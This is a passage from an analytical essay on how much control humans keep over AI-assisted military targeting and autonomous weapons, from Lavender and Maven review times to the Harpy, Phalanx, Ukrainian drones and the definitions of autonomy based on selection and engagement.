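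Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the two accounts agree that a machine first sifts a mass of data. They differ over what happens next, particularly whether an analyst examines the intelligence behind a name before the name goes to the people who plan the strike. If an analyst does, Lavender works much like a specialised search engine, but if not, the list largely determines who is attacked. The IDF statement describes what analysts must do and the officers describe what they did, so both could be accurate. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the IDF's systems, but finds that the evidence points to more concern with speed than with accuracy.

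### Throughput and review times

The most repeated figure about Maven, that 20 people can do the work of 2,000, comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one exercise in the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon series. She reports that the corps, using the Maven Smart System with roughly 20 people, matched the performance of a celebrated American targeting cell from the Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff.

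If the two cells really had equal output, output per person rose about a hundredfold. But Probasco doesn't give the number of targets per hour for either cell, so nobody can calculate targets per analyst-hour from her report. The settings also differed. Scarlet Dragon used practice targets, even when units fired live rounds, whereas the Iraq cell worked against an enemy who hid and moved.

Another popular figure, 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, was a goal rather than a measurement. Probasco presents it as something army leaders hoped to reach, and Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* calls it the "ultimate goal". The figure also includes decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, 20 people sharing the work would have 72 seconds for each decision, and one commander making them all would have 3.6 seconds.

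In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with help from the Maven Smart System. CSIS describes this as ten times what was possible before the system. The average of one target every 86 seconds doesn't show how long each review took, because many people work on different targets at once and staff can approve a fixed target weeks before a war. The pace later fell. Manson put the total at about 6,000 after ten days, or 600 a day, which would fit a campaign that opened with a prepared list. She also thought many of the targets may have been dynamic, which would have required quick decisions.

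The Innovator quotes Mark Montgomery, a retired US admiral, second-hand as saying that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day in Iran and striking most of them, with a human "still in the loop". Even if his numbers are right, we can't tell from them why the other targets were not struck. Reviewers may have found mistakes, or no aircraft may have been free.

The Israeli throughput figures need similar care. Aviv Kochavi, who led the IDF until 2023, said that its target division produced 100 targets a day in the May 2021 war, compared with 50 a year in Gaza before then. At that rate, it would have produced about 1,100 targets in the 11-day war. He said the air force attacked half of them, which would be about 550. But another account attributes only about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck in that war to the Gospel. Kochavi was describing a division with hundreds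 of staff, so he may have counted targets that people found by other means.

A lecturer interviewed by NPR gave one of the few comparisons that include staff numbers. He estimated that 20 intelligence officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel could produce 200 in 10 to 12 days. That would make the software 50 to 120 times as fast. If the officers worked eight-hour days on nothing else, each target took 480 to 960 hours of their combined work. His estimate for the Gospel doesn't include the number of people who worked with it, so again we can't calculate a comparable rate per analyst.

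The best-known figure for Lavender is about "20 seconds", the time that one of Abraham's sources said officers would typically spend on each target before authorising a bombing, to make sure the person was male (Longreads, 2024). A source identified as B. spoke of "just a few seconds" (Common Dreams). Neither figure comes from a log or a timed sample. Fortune repeated the officers' accounts but noted that it could not verify them.

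At 20 seconds each, reviewing all 37,000 names would take about 206 hours, roughly a working week for five people. The officer who gave the figure reportedly handled dozens of targets a day. Even a hundred would have taken little more than half an hour, so a shortage of time doesn't fully explain why the reviews were so short. A better explanation may be that, according to the same article, the army did not require officers to check why the machine had chosen a person or to look at the raw intelligence.

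### Two stages out of six

In July 2026 Airwars and the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive investigation of a fictional strike. It follows the strike through six stages: sensors and data, surveillance, intelligence and identification, selection, strike, and damage assessment. Airwars says that advanced militaries already use the technology shown.

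In the story, software flags unusual activity at a disused community centre. A phone enters the area and sends a text, and a program's translation of it includes the words "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect, and the duty translator is away. Another program matches the phone to a man called Christo and gives him a score of seven out of ten, the lowest that counts as membership of the enemy army. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips part of it and confirms the score.

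Antipov (2026), in the Russian news article *Человек в контуре — только на бумаге* ("Human in the loop, only on paper"), reports the investigation's finding that in some operations people took part directly in two of these six stages and partly supervised a third. The other three ran automatically. Antipov's headline has AI running four of the six stages, which is correct only if the partly supervised stage counts as automated.

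Antipov attributes the count to a recent book on American military AI, presumably Manson's, rather than to the fictional case, and names neither the operations nor the stages. As a step allocation, the count is two stages "in", one "on" and three "out", which can be arranged over six stages in 60 ways. A person might choose the target and order the strike, or might only set up the sensors and look at the photographs afterwards. The count is the same for both arrangements, although the first leaves people with far more control.

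Airwars' stages also differ from the six stages of the standard kill chain. Its first stage covers gathering data with decision-support systems, which usually happens before the chain begins or as part of "find", and its list has no separate stage for choosing a weapon. Dividing the process differently could change the count even if people did exactly the same things.

### What the approval is worth

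Suppose ten of every hundred targets a machine proposes are wrong. A reviewer who accepts everything lets all ten through, while one who catches half of the errors lets five through. Approval improves accuracy only if the reviewer knows something the software did not take into account, or has time to find it out.

According to the officers, Lavender's reviewers had very little of either. Fortune reports that Israeli intelligence knew the system was only 90 percent accurate in identifying militants. If that rate held for the whole list, 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were there by mistake. Checking that the target was male would catch some mix-ups, such as a phone that had passed to a man's wife, but not a man whom the system had wrongly scored as a militant.

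The reviewer's information can also come from other software. In the Airwars story, the analyst tries to check the score by scrolling through Christo's social media posts, but a program has translated those too. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who co-wrote the investigation, says in Antipov's article that an operator may see a post translated by an algorithm and have no way to check the translation. She argues that the phrase "human in the loop" often creates a false sense of control.

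Adding algorithms can make a target more or less reliable, depending on how they are connected. If five programs each feed the next, each is right nine times in ten, and nobody corrects errors along the way, all five will be right only 59 percent of the time (0.9^5). Programs that check one another reduce errors. If three detectors each mistake one harmless truck in ten for a launcher, and their mistakes are independent, all three will mistake the same truck only once in a thousand. The Maven Smart System's combined map can reduce false identifications in this way, but only when its sources do not share an error.

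Even a reviewer with good evidence may not use it. Airwars and Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, point to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, as Sharkey does. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf describes it as a known human weakness that gets worse under the time pressure of war. Neither she nor the Airwars project measures it, and the analyst who gives in to it in the story is fictional.

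The Tomahawk experiment that Sharkey cites did measure the effect, and its results support the critics about the direction. But they give little idea of how large the effect would be in a case like Lavender's, because redirecting a missile is a different task from judging whether a man belongs to an armed group. Estimating the size would require knowing what share of wrong proposals the reviewers rejected, and the published figures on Maven, the Gospel and Lavender measure speed and volume instead.

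People do catch some errors. According to an Associated Press investigation that Khlaaf recounts, somebody noticed that people had ended up on a target list because software translating intercepted Arabic for the Israeli military had confused a "payment" with a "payload". Probasco reports that during Scarlet Dragon, soldiers saw that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and the developers improved it.

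The argument for the software is that it gives commanders more knowledge and more time to think about it. CSIS argues that the Maven Smart System can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality". A commander can see where friendly forces and civilians are on the same map as the target, and analysts can concentrate on the images that matter. CSIS bases its claim on how the system works and on reports from its users and makers, rather than on a comparison of good and bad decisions.

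Cukor's figures allow a rough test of the argument. Suppose a target once took 100 minutes of staff time, 97 for collecting data and 3 for analysis. If software does all the collecting and the same staff handle ten times as many targets, they have 10 minutes to analyze each one, more than three times as long as before. But an official at the US agency that handles satellite intelligence told Manson that language models add a fivefold increase in speed to the tenfold increase from computer vision. The time for analysis would fall below the original 3 minutes once staff handled more than about 33 times as many targets, and at fifty times as many it would be 2 minutes.

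Cukor was speaking loosely, so the exact threshold means little. But the calculation shows that both sides can be right about the same software. The software can leave people more or less time to judge each target, depending on whether commanders use the time it saves to examine targets more carefully or to strike more often.

Evidence from actual strikes is scarce and so far offers little support for the optimists' view. Shabibi found that civilian harm in the American campaign in Somalia increased after Maven's models arrived there in December 2017, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This does not prove that Maven caused the increase, since harm can also rise when a force strikes more often or under looser rules.

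Outsiders also have difficulty learning when AI was involved. The number of strikes in Iraq and Syria that Maven assisted is still secret. According to Drone Wars UK's *Killing By Code*, the United States has accepted that a civilian died in a series of strikes in February 2024 that it had earlier described as Maven-assisted. But Antipov reports that military bodies have said the exact part AI played in individual strikes cannot be determined. In the first days of the Iran war, an attack on a school in Minab caused about 160 civilian casualties. Khlaaf says it remains unclear whether AI contributed.

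### Why the software is usually not called a weapon

The Maven Smart System falls outside the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon because a person has to order the strike. Probasco therefore calls it a decision-support system. The Gospel and Lavender also fall outside the definition, since both produce recommendations that a person can refuse.

American officials stress the importance of human approval. Cukor insisted from the start that humans should make the final decisions about targeting, according to Inside Story's review of Manson's book. During the Iran war, Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said humans will always decide "what to shoot and what not to shoot, and when to shoot".

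There are good reasons to keep the distinction. A recommendation does not lead to a strike unless a person approves it. The approval also identifies someone who can be asked to justify the strike. And if any software that influenced the choice of a target counted as a weapon, it would be hard to explain why a translation program or a satellite map did not.

Khlaaf accepts the definition but calls the separation "pretty superficial in practice". She thinks that if a person only rubber-stamps what the machine proposes, the result is little different from a machine deciding alone. In that case, calling the software decision support makes its errors look harmless, because a human is supposed to correct them. The objection about rubber-stamping also comes up in the Geneva talks. Ekelhof's emphasis on planning raises a related worry that much of the selection has happened before anyone is asked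 to approve a strike.

American support for Ukraine in 2022 showed that the name people give to software's output can matter a great deal. A US targeting cell in Europe used Maven to find Russian tanks and passed their positions to Ukrainian forces, who sometimes acted on them within seconds. Manson says the Americans called these positions "points of information", a phrase chosen to fall just short of the legal definition of a target. Because the Americans found the tanks and the Ukrainians decided to fire, each side formally did only part of the targeting.

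If a force connected the Maven Smart System to a missile battery and set it to approve every recommendation automatically, the combination would meet the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. The software that finds and ranks the targets would be the same as before. The definition depends on whether a person has to approve the target, regardless of whether that person has 20 seconds and a name or three weeks and a team of analysts.

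CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* and DiNapoli would both close this gap by covering the software directly. Another approach is to leave the software outside the definition and set a standard that the person's approval must meet.

Governments have made little progress on such a standard. The British Ministry of Defence requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in systems that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase that Drone Wars UK dismisses as too vague to mean anything. The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional debate, says published Australian doctrine does not yet contain a standard for a commander who has less than 90 seconds to act on a recommendation written by AI.

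## What a weapon decides after release

After people approve a target, someone still has to release a weapon, and the weapon's sensors and software then control part of the attack. How much they control depends on what people decided beforehand. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb has already chosen where it will land, whereas a ship's crew that switches its Phalanx gun to automatic mode has chosen only what kind of approaching object the gun will fire at.

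### Coordinates, emissions and late locks

A GPS-guided bomb flies to coordinates that people choose before release. As it falls, it compares its position with those coordinates and adjusts only its path. The pilot may also have little to decide. *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (Saxon, 2016) describes missions with preselected targets, on which pilots check that their weapons hold the right coordinates and seem to be working, then drop them. An Italian general and former fighter pilot told Saxon that responsibility for bombing the correct target rests with the chain of command and the officer who approved the mission.

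A bomb guided to set coordinates flies to them regardless of what is there. If a bus stops on a targeted bridge after release, the guidance system will not detect it. A cruise missile may fly for several hours, according to Scharre and Horowitz. People then have to judge the likely harm to civilians from the target's nature and location, without a current view of it. Laser guidance keeps a person involved for longer, because the bomb flies towards a spot that an aircrew or soldiers on the ground mark with a laser, and in principle they can move the spot while the bomb is falling.

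The American HARM (high-speed anti-radiation missile) homes on the transmissions of an enemy radar. Its operator has to fire it at a particular radar, so a person chooses the target, but the missile's path is not fixed at launch. Radar crews know that their transmissions can guide a missile to them, so they often switch the radar off. A missile that relies on the signal alone then has nothing to follow and may miss.

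Some missiles, such as the AMRAAM, can lock on after launch if the target is at first too far away for the seeker to sense. The Wren, a German acoustic torpedo of the Second World War, already worked this way. The submarine's crew chose the ship and the direction, and the torpedo ran straight for 400 metres before switching on its two underwater microphones. The microphones could then pick up another ship's propeller, but the crew limited that risk by firing only at a ship they had found. Scharre and Horowitz conclude that one has to know how crews use such a weapon, as well as how its seeker works, to tell what kind of weapon it is.

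A person can also choose a group of targets without assigning individual targets within it. The American sensor fuzed weapon releases several smaller munitions, each with its own seeker, over a cluster of tanks. The person who launches it knows which cluster it will attack, but not which munition will hit which tank. The Pentagon's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that attack a group chosen by a person.

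### When homing becomes choosing

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering weapon, selects its specific target after launch. It is a missile that can circle over an area until it finds something to attack. Before launch, people set the area, the route and the types of radar that count as targets. The Harpy then flies a search pattern and dives into any transmitting radar that matches. People do not choose which specific radar it hits, or where and when, and it may not hit one at all.

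The manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, told Saxon in 2015 that "there is always a man-in-the-loop in all target acquisition processes", but its publicity described the Harpy as detecting and destroying radars autonomously. Differences between models may explain part of the contradiction. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study by Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that the original Harpy works entirely on its own, while its successors, the Harop and the Harpy NG, also have a mode with an operator. Azerbaijan reportedly used that mode when it attacked Armenian targets with the Harop in April 2016. Boulanin and Verbruggen call this mode "human-in-the-loop", but they describe an operator who supervises the weapon and can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact. By Scharre and Horowitz's definitions,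 this operator would be on the loop unless the weapon also waits for approval.

The Harpy does not need a cleverer seeker than a homing missile. Scharre and Horowitz compare it with the HARM, which also attacks radars:

| | HARM | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum range | 90 km | 500 km |
| Top speed | over 1,200 km/h | 185 km/h |
| Time in the air | about 4.5 minutes | at least 2.7 hours |
| What the operator must know | A particular radar to attack | An area where radars may be |

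The Harpy flies five to six times as far as the HARM but stays up 36 times as long. The extra time matters because radars switch on and off. A HARM fired in the hope that a radar will appear would probably run out of fuel first, whereas a Harpy can wait for a silent radar to start transmitting.

As a missile's search area grows, its role shifts from homing on a target to choosing one. Suppose radars of one type stand at random across a region, on average one per 1,000 square kilometres, and an operator fires at one of them. The chance that another radar of the same type is inside the search area is 1 − e^(−dA), where d is the density of radars and A is the area. That chance is about 1 percent if the seeker searches 10 square kilometres around the chosen radar, nearly 10 percent for 100 square kilometres, and 63 percent for 1,000. The seeker and the stored description are the same in all three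 cases, but the operator can say with some confidence which radar the missile will hit when the area is smallest, and can name only the type when it is largest.

The number of possible targets depends on how densely they are grouped as well as on the size of the area the weapon searches. Ten square kilometres of desert might contain one tank, but the same area around a crossroads during an offensive might contain fifty. A missile with a short flight can therefore select among many targets, even though its designers meant it to home on one.

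Some missiles are designed to select their own targets. Britain's Dual-Mode Brimstone and Norway's Naval Strike Missile fly like ordinary guided missiles, but Boulanin and Verbruggen report that operators can give them an area and a type of target instead of a specific one. Brimstone looks for armoured vehicles and reportedly uses radar images to reject cars, buses and buildings. The Norwegian missile compares what its infrared seeker detects with models of ships that operators have built from photographs. It can recognise a ship's class and select the point of impact. Its maker puts the chance of hitting a civilian ship by mistake at close to zero, but has a commercial interest in that estimate.

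These missiles weaken Scharre and Horowitz's argument that a guided munition is useless unless the operator knows the specific target. A missile can be useful when the operator knows an area contains tanks but not exactly where each one is, although a HARM fired at random into an empty area would be useless.

Waiting can have the same effect as widening the search. The PMK-2, a sea mine that Scharre and Horowitz list as in service with Russia and China, lies under water until a ship passes, then releases a torpedo to chase it. The torpedo's search may be no wider than the Wren's, but the crew that fired the Wren had already found a ship, while the people who laid the mine could not know which ship would set it off.

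Recognition errors also depend on what the weapon looks for. Zachary Kallenborn, an analyst, told the technology site The Verge that a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in a backpack. A camera program looking for soldiers, however, might mistake the child for one. The Harpy's targets, radars, are therefore fairly easy to recognise, but a matching signal does not show who is standing next to the radar.

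### The Phalanx gun

The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, is a ship's last line of defence. Sari writes that more than twenty countries have adopted it since the US Navy introduced it in 1980. According to the US Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), the gun itself searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets, and performs kill assessment, which means checking whether the target has been destroyed.

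According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the computer calculates whether each object its radar detects is getting closer, whether the object's predicted path would hit the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun fires only at objects heading for the ship at a speed between two limits, which the crew can adjust. So before any attack, people have decided where the ship is, which mode the gun is in and what range of speeds counts as a threat, but not which object to shoot at, when to fire, how much to fire or when to stop.

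None of the three checks establishes what the object is or whose it is. Longer-range air-defence systems often send an electronic query to tell friends from enemies, but Boulanin and Verbruggen say this is uncommon on close-in guns. A friendly aircraft flying towards the ship at the wrong speed could pass all three checks. The Phalanx relies on very few harmless objects flying straight at a warship at missile speed. The Harpy has a more exact description of its target than the Phalanx, but searches a much larger area.

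A crew can override the gun in automatic mode, but the value of this override is disputed. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued 28 air-defence systems and examined failures in which four systems brought down airliners or friendly military aircraft. They argue that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, and that their few remaining tasks are "impossibly complex". An operator who has done nothing for hours may have a few seconds to work out that the computer is wrong.

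People can also make mistakes when the computer is right. On 3 July 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Its Aegis system had correctly reported that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal, according to Boulanin and Verbruggen, but the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook it for a diving fighter. Having a person decide whether to fire did not prevent the mistake. The Phalanx would not necessarily do better, because its checks on speed and direction do not distinguish an airliner from a bomber.

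### Drones that take over the final approach

In Ukraine, automation of the last part of an attack has spread mainly because of jamming. Both sides use first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies through a video link and crashes into the target. The link often fails close to the target. Janes reported that a Ukrainian deputy minister told a forum in Poland in June 2024 that operators of AI-equipped drones typically selected the target from 500 to 1,000 metres away, roughly the distance at which Russian jammers operated. The drone could then finish the attack without the link.

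By late 2025, autonomous guidance in a drone's final approach was no longer experimental. That November, RBC-Ukraine, citing Le Monde, described a module called TFL-1 that guides an FPV drone over its last 400 to 500 metres. The first ten test launches all hit, but that is too few to establish how reliable the module is in combat. A drone flying at 120 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 15 seconds, so the pilot's last decision may come that long before impact.

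Trench Art dates the technique's large-scale use on short-range FPV drones to 2025 and its spread to larger, fixed-wing "middle strike" drones to 2026. In May 2026, UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* described software that can lock on to people as well as vehicles.

In a typical FPV attack, the pilot chooses a particular truck and the software has to keep following it, so the drone is more like a homing missile than a Harpy. But to follow the truck by camera, the software has to identify it again in every new frame, and smoke, trees or a similar truck can cause it to make a mistake. Footage from January 2024 appears to show such a failure in a Russian Lancet-3 drone, which locked on to an armoured vehicle, then swerved at the last minute and hit a pile of debris, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*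 (2025). If the pilot had chosen the vehicle, the drone hit something else even though a human was in the loop for selecting the target.

With other drones, the software notices the target first. The P1-Sun Long is a Ukrainian interceptor that hunts Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities. An operator flies it to where Shaheds are likely to be. The software then detects one before the operator does and draws a rectangle round it, and the operator clicks on the rectangle, according to StrategyPage's *Ukrainian Drone AI Terminal Guidance* (July 2026). The click keeps a person in the loop, but the software has already found the target and then steers the interceptor to it.

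It is less clear how much Ukraine's long-range strike drones decide after release. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) relays a ministry's description of how they switch from manual guidance to autonomous control for the final approach. Without reliable satellite navigation, the drone navigates by comparing roads, rivers and other features on camera with stored satellite images. Near the end of the flight, software analyses live video to identify military equipment. If a planner has already chosen a particular launcher at a particular site, the software only corrects the aim. But if the drone attacks whatever suitable equipment it finds there, it is selecting a target from a category, as a Harpy does.

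Most accounts suggest that complete autonomy remains rare. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems automate functions such as tracking and last-mile navigation but typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely on their own. A programmer with Ukraine's National Guard called this "task-level autonomy" in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. As late as September 2026, McAuliffe wrote in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones* that fully autonomous drones did not yet dominate the battlefield, though she thought hundreds or thousands of them could be operating within a few years.

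In a later investigation, the Molfar Intelligence Institute and the Ukrainian site AIN cite Ukrainian intelligence reports that Russia now has drones and cruise missiles that can search for and choose targets themselves. Ukrainian intelligence has good access to Russian wreckage but also an interest in publicising the threat. Both assessments can be right, since a few such weapons could be in use without dominating the battlefield.

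### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people concerns the Kargu-2, a Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021) reported to the Security Council on fighting near Tripoli in 2020, in which the Turkish-backed government's forces drove back Khalifa Haftar's. The panel wrote that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters and supply convoys. It added that the autonomous weapons had been "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. Rešlová reproduces the passage in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the website of the International Committee of the Red Cross.

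This wording is ambiguous, though news reports took it to mean that a robot had hunted people on its own. The "or" leaves open which weapon carried out which attack. A drone that can attack without a data link may also have had a working link at the time. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted that the panel did not say for certain that the systems had killed anyone.

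Turkish officials and the manufacturer, STM, denied that the drones had chosen their own targets. Military sources told Al-Monitor that the drones flew to the target area by themselves and that operators then decided whether to strike (*Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots*, 2021). STM's chief executive said that an operator has to press a button (EurAsian Times). İsmail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, also denied the claim but conceded that Turkey had the technology to field such a capability (TurDef, *Demir Denies UN Report*). All of them had reason to deny it, but the passage that Rešlová reproduces includes no flight log or recording showing that the software chose a target.

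Under either account, the drone could have flown to the area by itself. The accounts conflict over whether a person or the drone found the vehicles or fighters there, and over which of them decided to attack. Kallenborn said that a Kargu-2 "used autonomously will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Neither witnesses on the ground nor anyone examining photographs of the wreckage could have told the difference. To determine which it was, an inspector would need the drone's software settings and communications record.

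### Assessment and the next shot

A bomb, a HARM and a Harpy all destroy themselves in the attack, so somebody or something else has to judge the result. After a planned strike, people usually do this. If aircraft bomb a railway bridge, for example, analysts compare pictures from before and after and report whether trains can still cross. If they can, the commander decides whether to attack again, since the first approval does not automatically cover a second strike. Staff may choose another weapon or aiming point, and they have time to notice if a relief convoy has begun to use the road under the bridge.

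The Phalanx gun remains in place after it fires, so it can check the result and fire again. An older US Department of Defense fact sheet, *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, lists kill assessment and cease fire as the last of its automatic functions. After the gun fires, the radar measures what is left in the air, and the computer continues firing or stops. In the outer control loop, the crew switches the gun to automatic, watches it and can switch it off. Automating the assessment creates an inner loop of firing and checking that needs no further action from the crew.

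Ammunition limits the inner loop. The Navy lists a magazine of 1,550 rounds and a firing rate of 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles and aircraft, which allows about 21 seconds of firing. The gun may engage several targets in that time, and each assessment also determines when it can turn to the next one.

A hypothetical example shows the effect of checking for a hit after each burst. Suppose one burst has a 70 percent chance of destroying an incoming missile and there is time for three. Firing all three regardless gives a 97 percent chance of success (1 − 0.3³). A gun that reliably detects a hit and stops has the same chance of success but uses only 1.39 bursts on average, which saves ammunition for the next missile. If the gun mistakes one miss in ten for a hit, it sometimes stops too early, and the chance of success falls to 94 percent. If it mistakes a hit for a miss, it wastes a burst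 on falling debris.

Stopping too early is clearly the worse error for a ship under attack, but on land, continuing too long may be worse. A system might hit a truck, wrongly judge it to be intact and strike again two minutes later, when people have come to help the wounded. A person may have approved the first attack, but nobody has considered the second. Designers could prevent this by making the system wait for a new approval after each assessment. The delay would matter little if the truck were already stationary, but a gun defending a ship would not have time to wait.

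Several expendable weapons can together form a similar loop. Israel Aerospace Industries advertised using multiple Harpies to suppress radars across a wide area. If the first one misses and the radar keeps transmitting, another can attack it, so the signal serves as a crude assessment of the first attack. This method fails if the crew turns the radar off, because a Harpy can't distinguish a silent radar from a destroyed one. Brimstone missiles can instead coordinate before impact. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, missiles fired together can avoid hitting the same vehicle or attack in a staggered order. In that case the operator can plan for repeat fire without any check on whether the first missile worked.

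### Five systems compared

The table below shows who or what performs each step for five of these systems. For the bomb, it assumes that people found and identified the target without the target-list software that forces now use. A question mark indicates a doubtful entry.

| System | Find | Fix | Track | Target | Engage | Assess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPS-guided bomb, planned strike | In | In | In | In | Out | In |
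| Lock-on-after-launch missile | In | In | Out? | In | Out | In |
| FPV drone with final-approach guidance | In | In | On? | In | On? | In |
| Harpy | Out | Out | Out | Out? | Out | In? |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | On | On | On | On? | On? | On? |

The tracking entry for the lock-on-after-launch missile covers the periods before and after release, but "out" describes only the second. Before release, the pilot follows the aircraft on radar and can decide that it is the wrong one. Afterwards, the seeker has to find the aircraft again, and nobody can correct it if the missile has no link to the pilot.

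While the video link works, an FPV pilot can still steer the drone away, so the pilot is on the loop for tracking and engaging. Once jamming cuts the link, the pilot is out of the loop for both. Forces install the module mainly to cope with jamming, so "out" is probably the more accurate label for the attacks in which the module matters most.

The "target" step includes both choosing a weapon and deciding to attack, which makes the Harpy's entry doubtful. People chose the weapon before launch, but they did not decide to attack the particular radar it found. The entry is "out" because the decision to attack has more serious consequences than the choice of weapon. Assessment is "in" if people study pictures of the radar site before sending anything else, but "out" if another Harpy is already overhead and attacks whatever still transmits.

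The Phalanx crew can stop the gun at any step, so "on the loop" is formally correct throughout. A supervisor may have time to intervene while the radar is searching or following a distant object, but the last three steps can be over too quickly. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers three kilometres in ten seconds. If a sailor needs eight of those seconds to understand what the gun is about to shoot at, only two are left to stop the gun.

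## The case for classifying by selection and engagement

The five systems in the table differ at almost every step, but they fall into two groups according to who or what chooses the particular object that the weapon strikes. A person chooses it for the GPS-guided bomb, the lock-on-after-launch missile and the FPV drone, while software chooses it for the Harpy and the Phalanx in automatic mode, within limits that people set beforehand. The most widely used test of autonomy follows this division, counting a weapon as autonomous if the machine both selects and engages the target, whatever the machine does at other steps.

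The classification needs both selection and engagement. A Harpy selects and engages targets on its own. A homing missile engages its target without help, but a person selected that target. Software such as Lavender may come close to selecting a person, but it cannot attack him.

### Why the choice of target matters most

In a 2014 article for the website Just Security, Scharre called the selection and engagement of specific targets "precisely the right place to focus attention". He disclosed that he had helped shape the Pentagon's policy while working there from 2008 to 2013. His co-author Horowitz later worked in the office that rewrote the directive, so the best-known defenders of this test also helped shape its official version.

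Part of the case for classifying weapons by selection and engagement is that many other tasks are already automated. Radars and computers find targets, track them and point them out to operators, and they often decide the exact moment to fire. Homing is close to a necessity against targets that move in three dimensions, such as aircraft and submarines. If automating any of these tasks made a weapon autonomous, most modern arsenals would qualify, and the word would no longer distinguish new weapons from existing ones. CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), a speech to the delegates in Geneva, compares such weapons to a self-driving car, which steers, brakes and may even plan the route, while a person presumably still chooses the destination.

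Other tests would cover too much, and this one focuses on the choice of a specific target, which is when somebody can judge whether attacking that particular thing is right. Before that choice, the machine has produced only candidates, which a person can still discard. The steps after it mostly carry out the decision. Scharre's pilot, who sees a group of vehicles before releasing a weapon, can consider whether those vehicles are a proper target, whereas someone who launches a Harpy can consider only the type of radar and the area.

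Keeping a person at this step also takes relatively little bandwidth. According to the CNAS speech, a person could approve newly found targets over a link no faster than a 1990s dial-up modem, far slower than the link a pilot needs to fly a drone by video. The argument fails only where there is no link at all, and the need to operate in those conditions is one reason armed forces might want autonomous weapons.

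A rival approach classifies weapons by how intelligent they are. British doctrine from 2017, since withdrawn, defined fully autonomous systems as machines able to understand "higher-level intent" and decide on a course of action without human oversight. In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, submitted to a British parliamentary inquiry in 2023, Watts endorsed the criticism that this definition set a very high and possibly unattainable bar. A Harpy would not meet it, because it cannot understand its commander's intent, yet it finds and destroys radars that no person selected.

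Scharre and Horowitz add that their test captures what people find chilling about a machine that decides whom to kill, and that organizations with very different aims already use something like it. In 2012 Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, described robots that "select targets and deliver force". The Pentagon, which opposes a ban, used nearly the same idea in its directive that year. This agreement makes it easier for opponents to argue about the same weapons, though it doesn't prove that the test is right.

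Another of their reasons in 2015 was that the test matched a common assumption that autonomous weapons generally did not exist yet. In February 2025 Russia deployed the V2U, a loitering weapon that can reportedly find, select and attack targets with no operator, according to Just Security's July 2026 article on the Pentagon's definitions. CSIS thinks nobody has yet fielded complete autonomy of this kind, though it says the V2U comes closest. If the reports are accurate, the test still classifies the V2U correctly, but its supporters can no longer rely on autonomous weapons being almost nonexistent.

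### Critical functions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) used a similar test in March 2014, when it brought experts together in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapons. Governments had not agreed on a definition, so for the meeting the ICRC defined autonomous weapons as those that can independently select and attack targets. It called acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions".

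The phrase "selection and engagement" separates tasks that bear directly on the use of force from tasks such as take-off and navigation. It also let lawyers and engineers discuss particular weapons without first agreeing on where "automated" ends and "autonomous" begins, because the classification depended on which task the machine had taken over, however simple its mechanism.

The ICRC's list of critical functions includes acquiring and tracking targets, which Scharre and Horowitz's test leaves out. Many weapons acquire or track targets automatically even though a person aims and fires them, and the Pentagon's directive expressly allows both functions in semi-autonomous weapons. If automating any one critical function made a weapon autonomous, a fighter's missiles could count as autonomous because of the aircraft's radar. The ICRC's definition uses the words "select and attack", which suggests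 that classification depends on those two functions and that acquiring and tracking are preliminary steps.

The two approaches also differ on existing weapons. Scharre and Horowitz think a definition is almost certainly wrong if it covers large numbers of them. The ICRC said in 2016 that it wanted a broad definition that included some weapons already in use, so that people could examine what made those weapons acceptable and what might make new ones unacceptable.

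### How large may a target group be?

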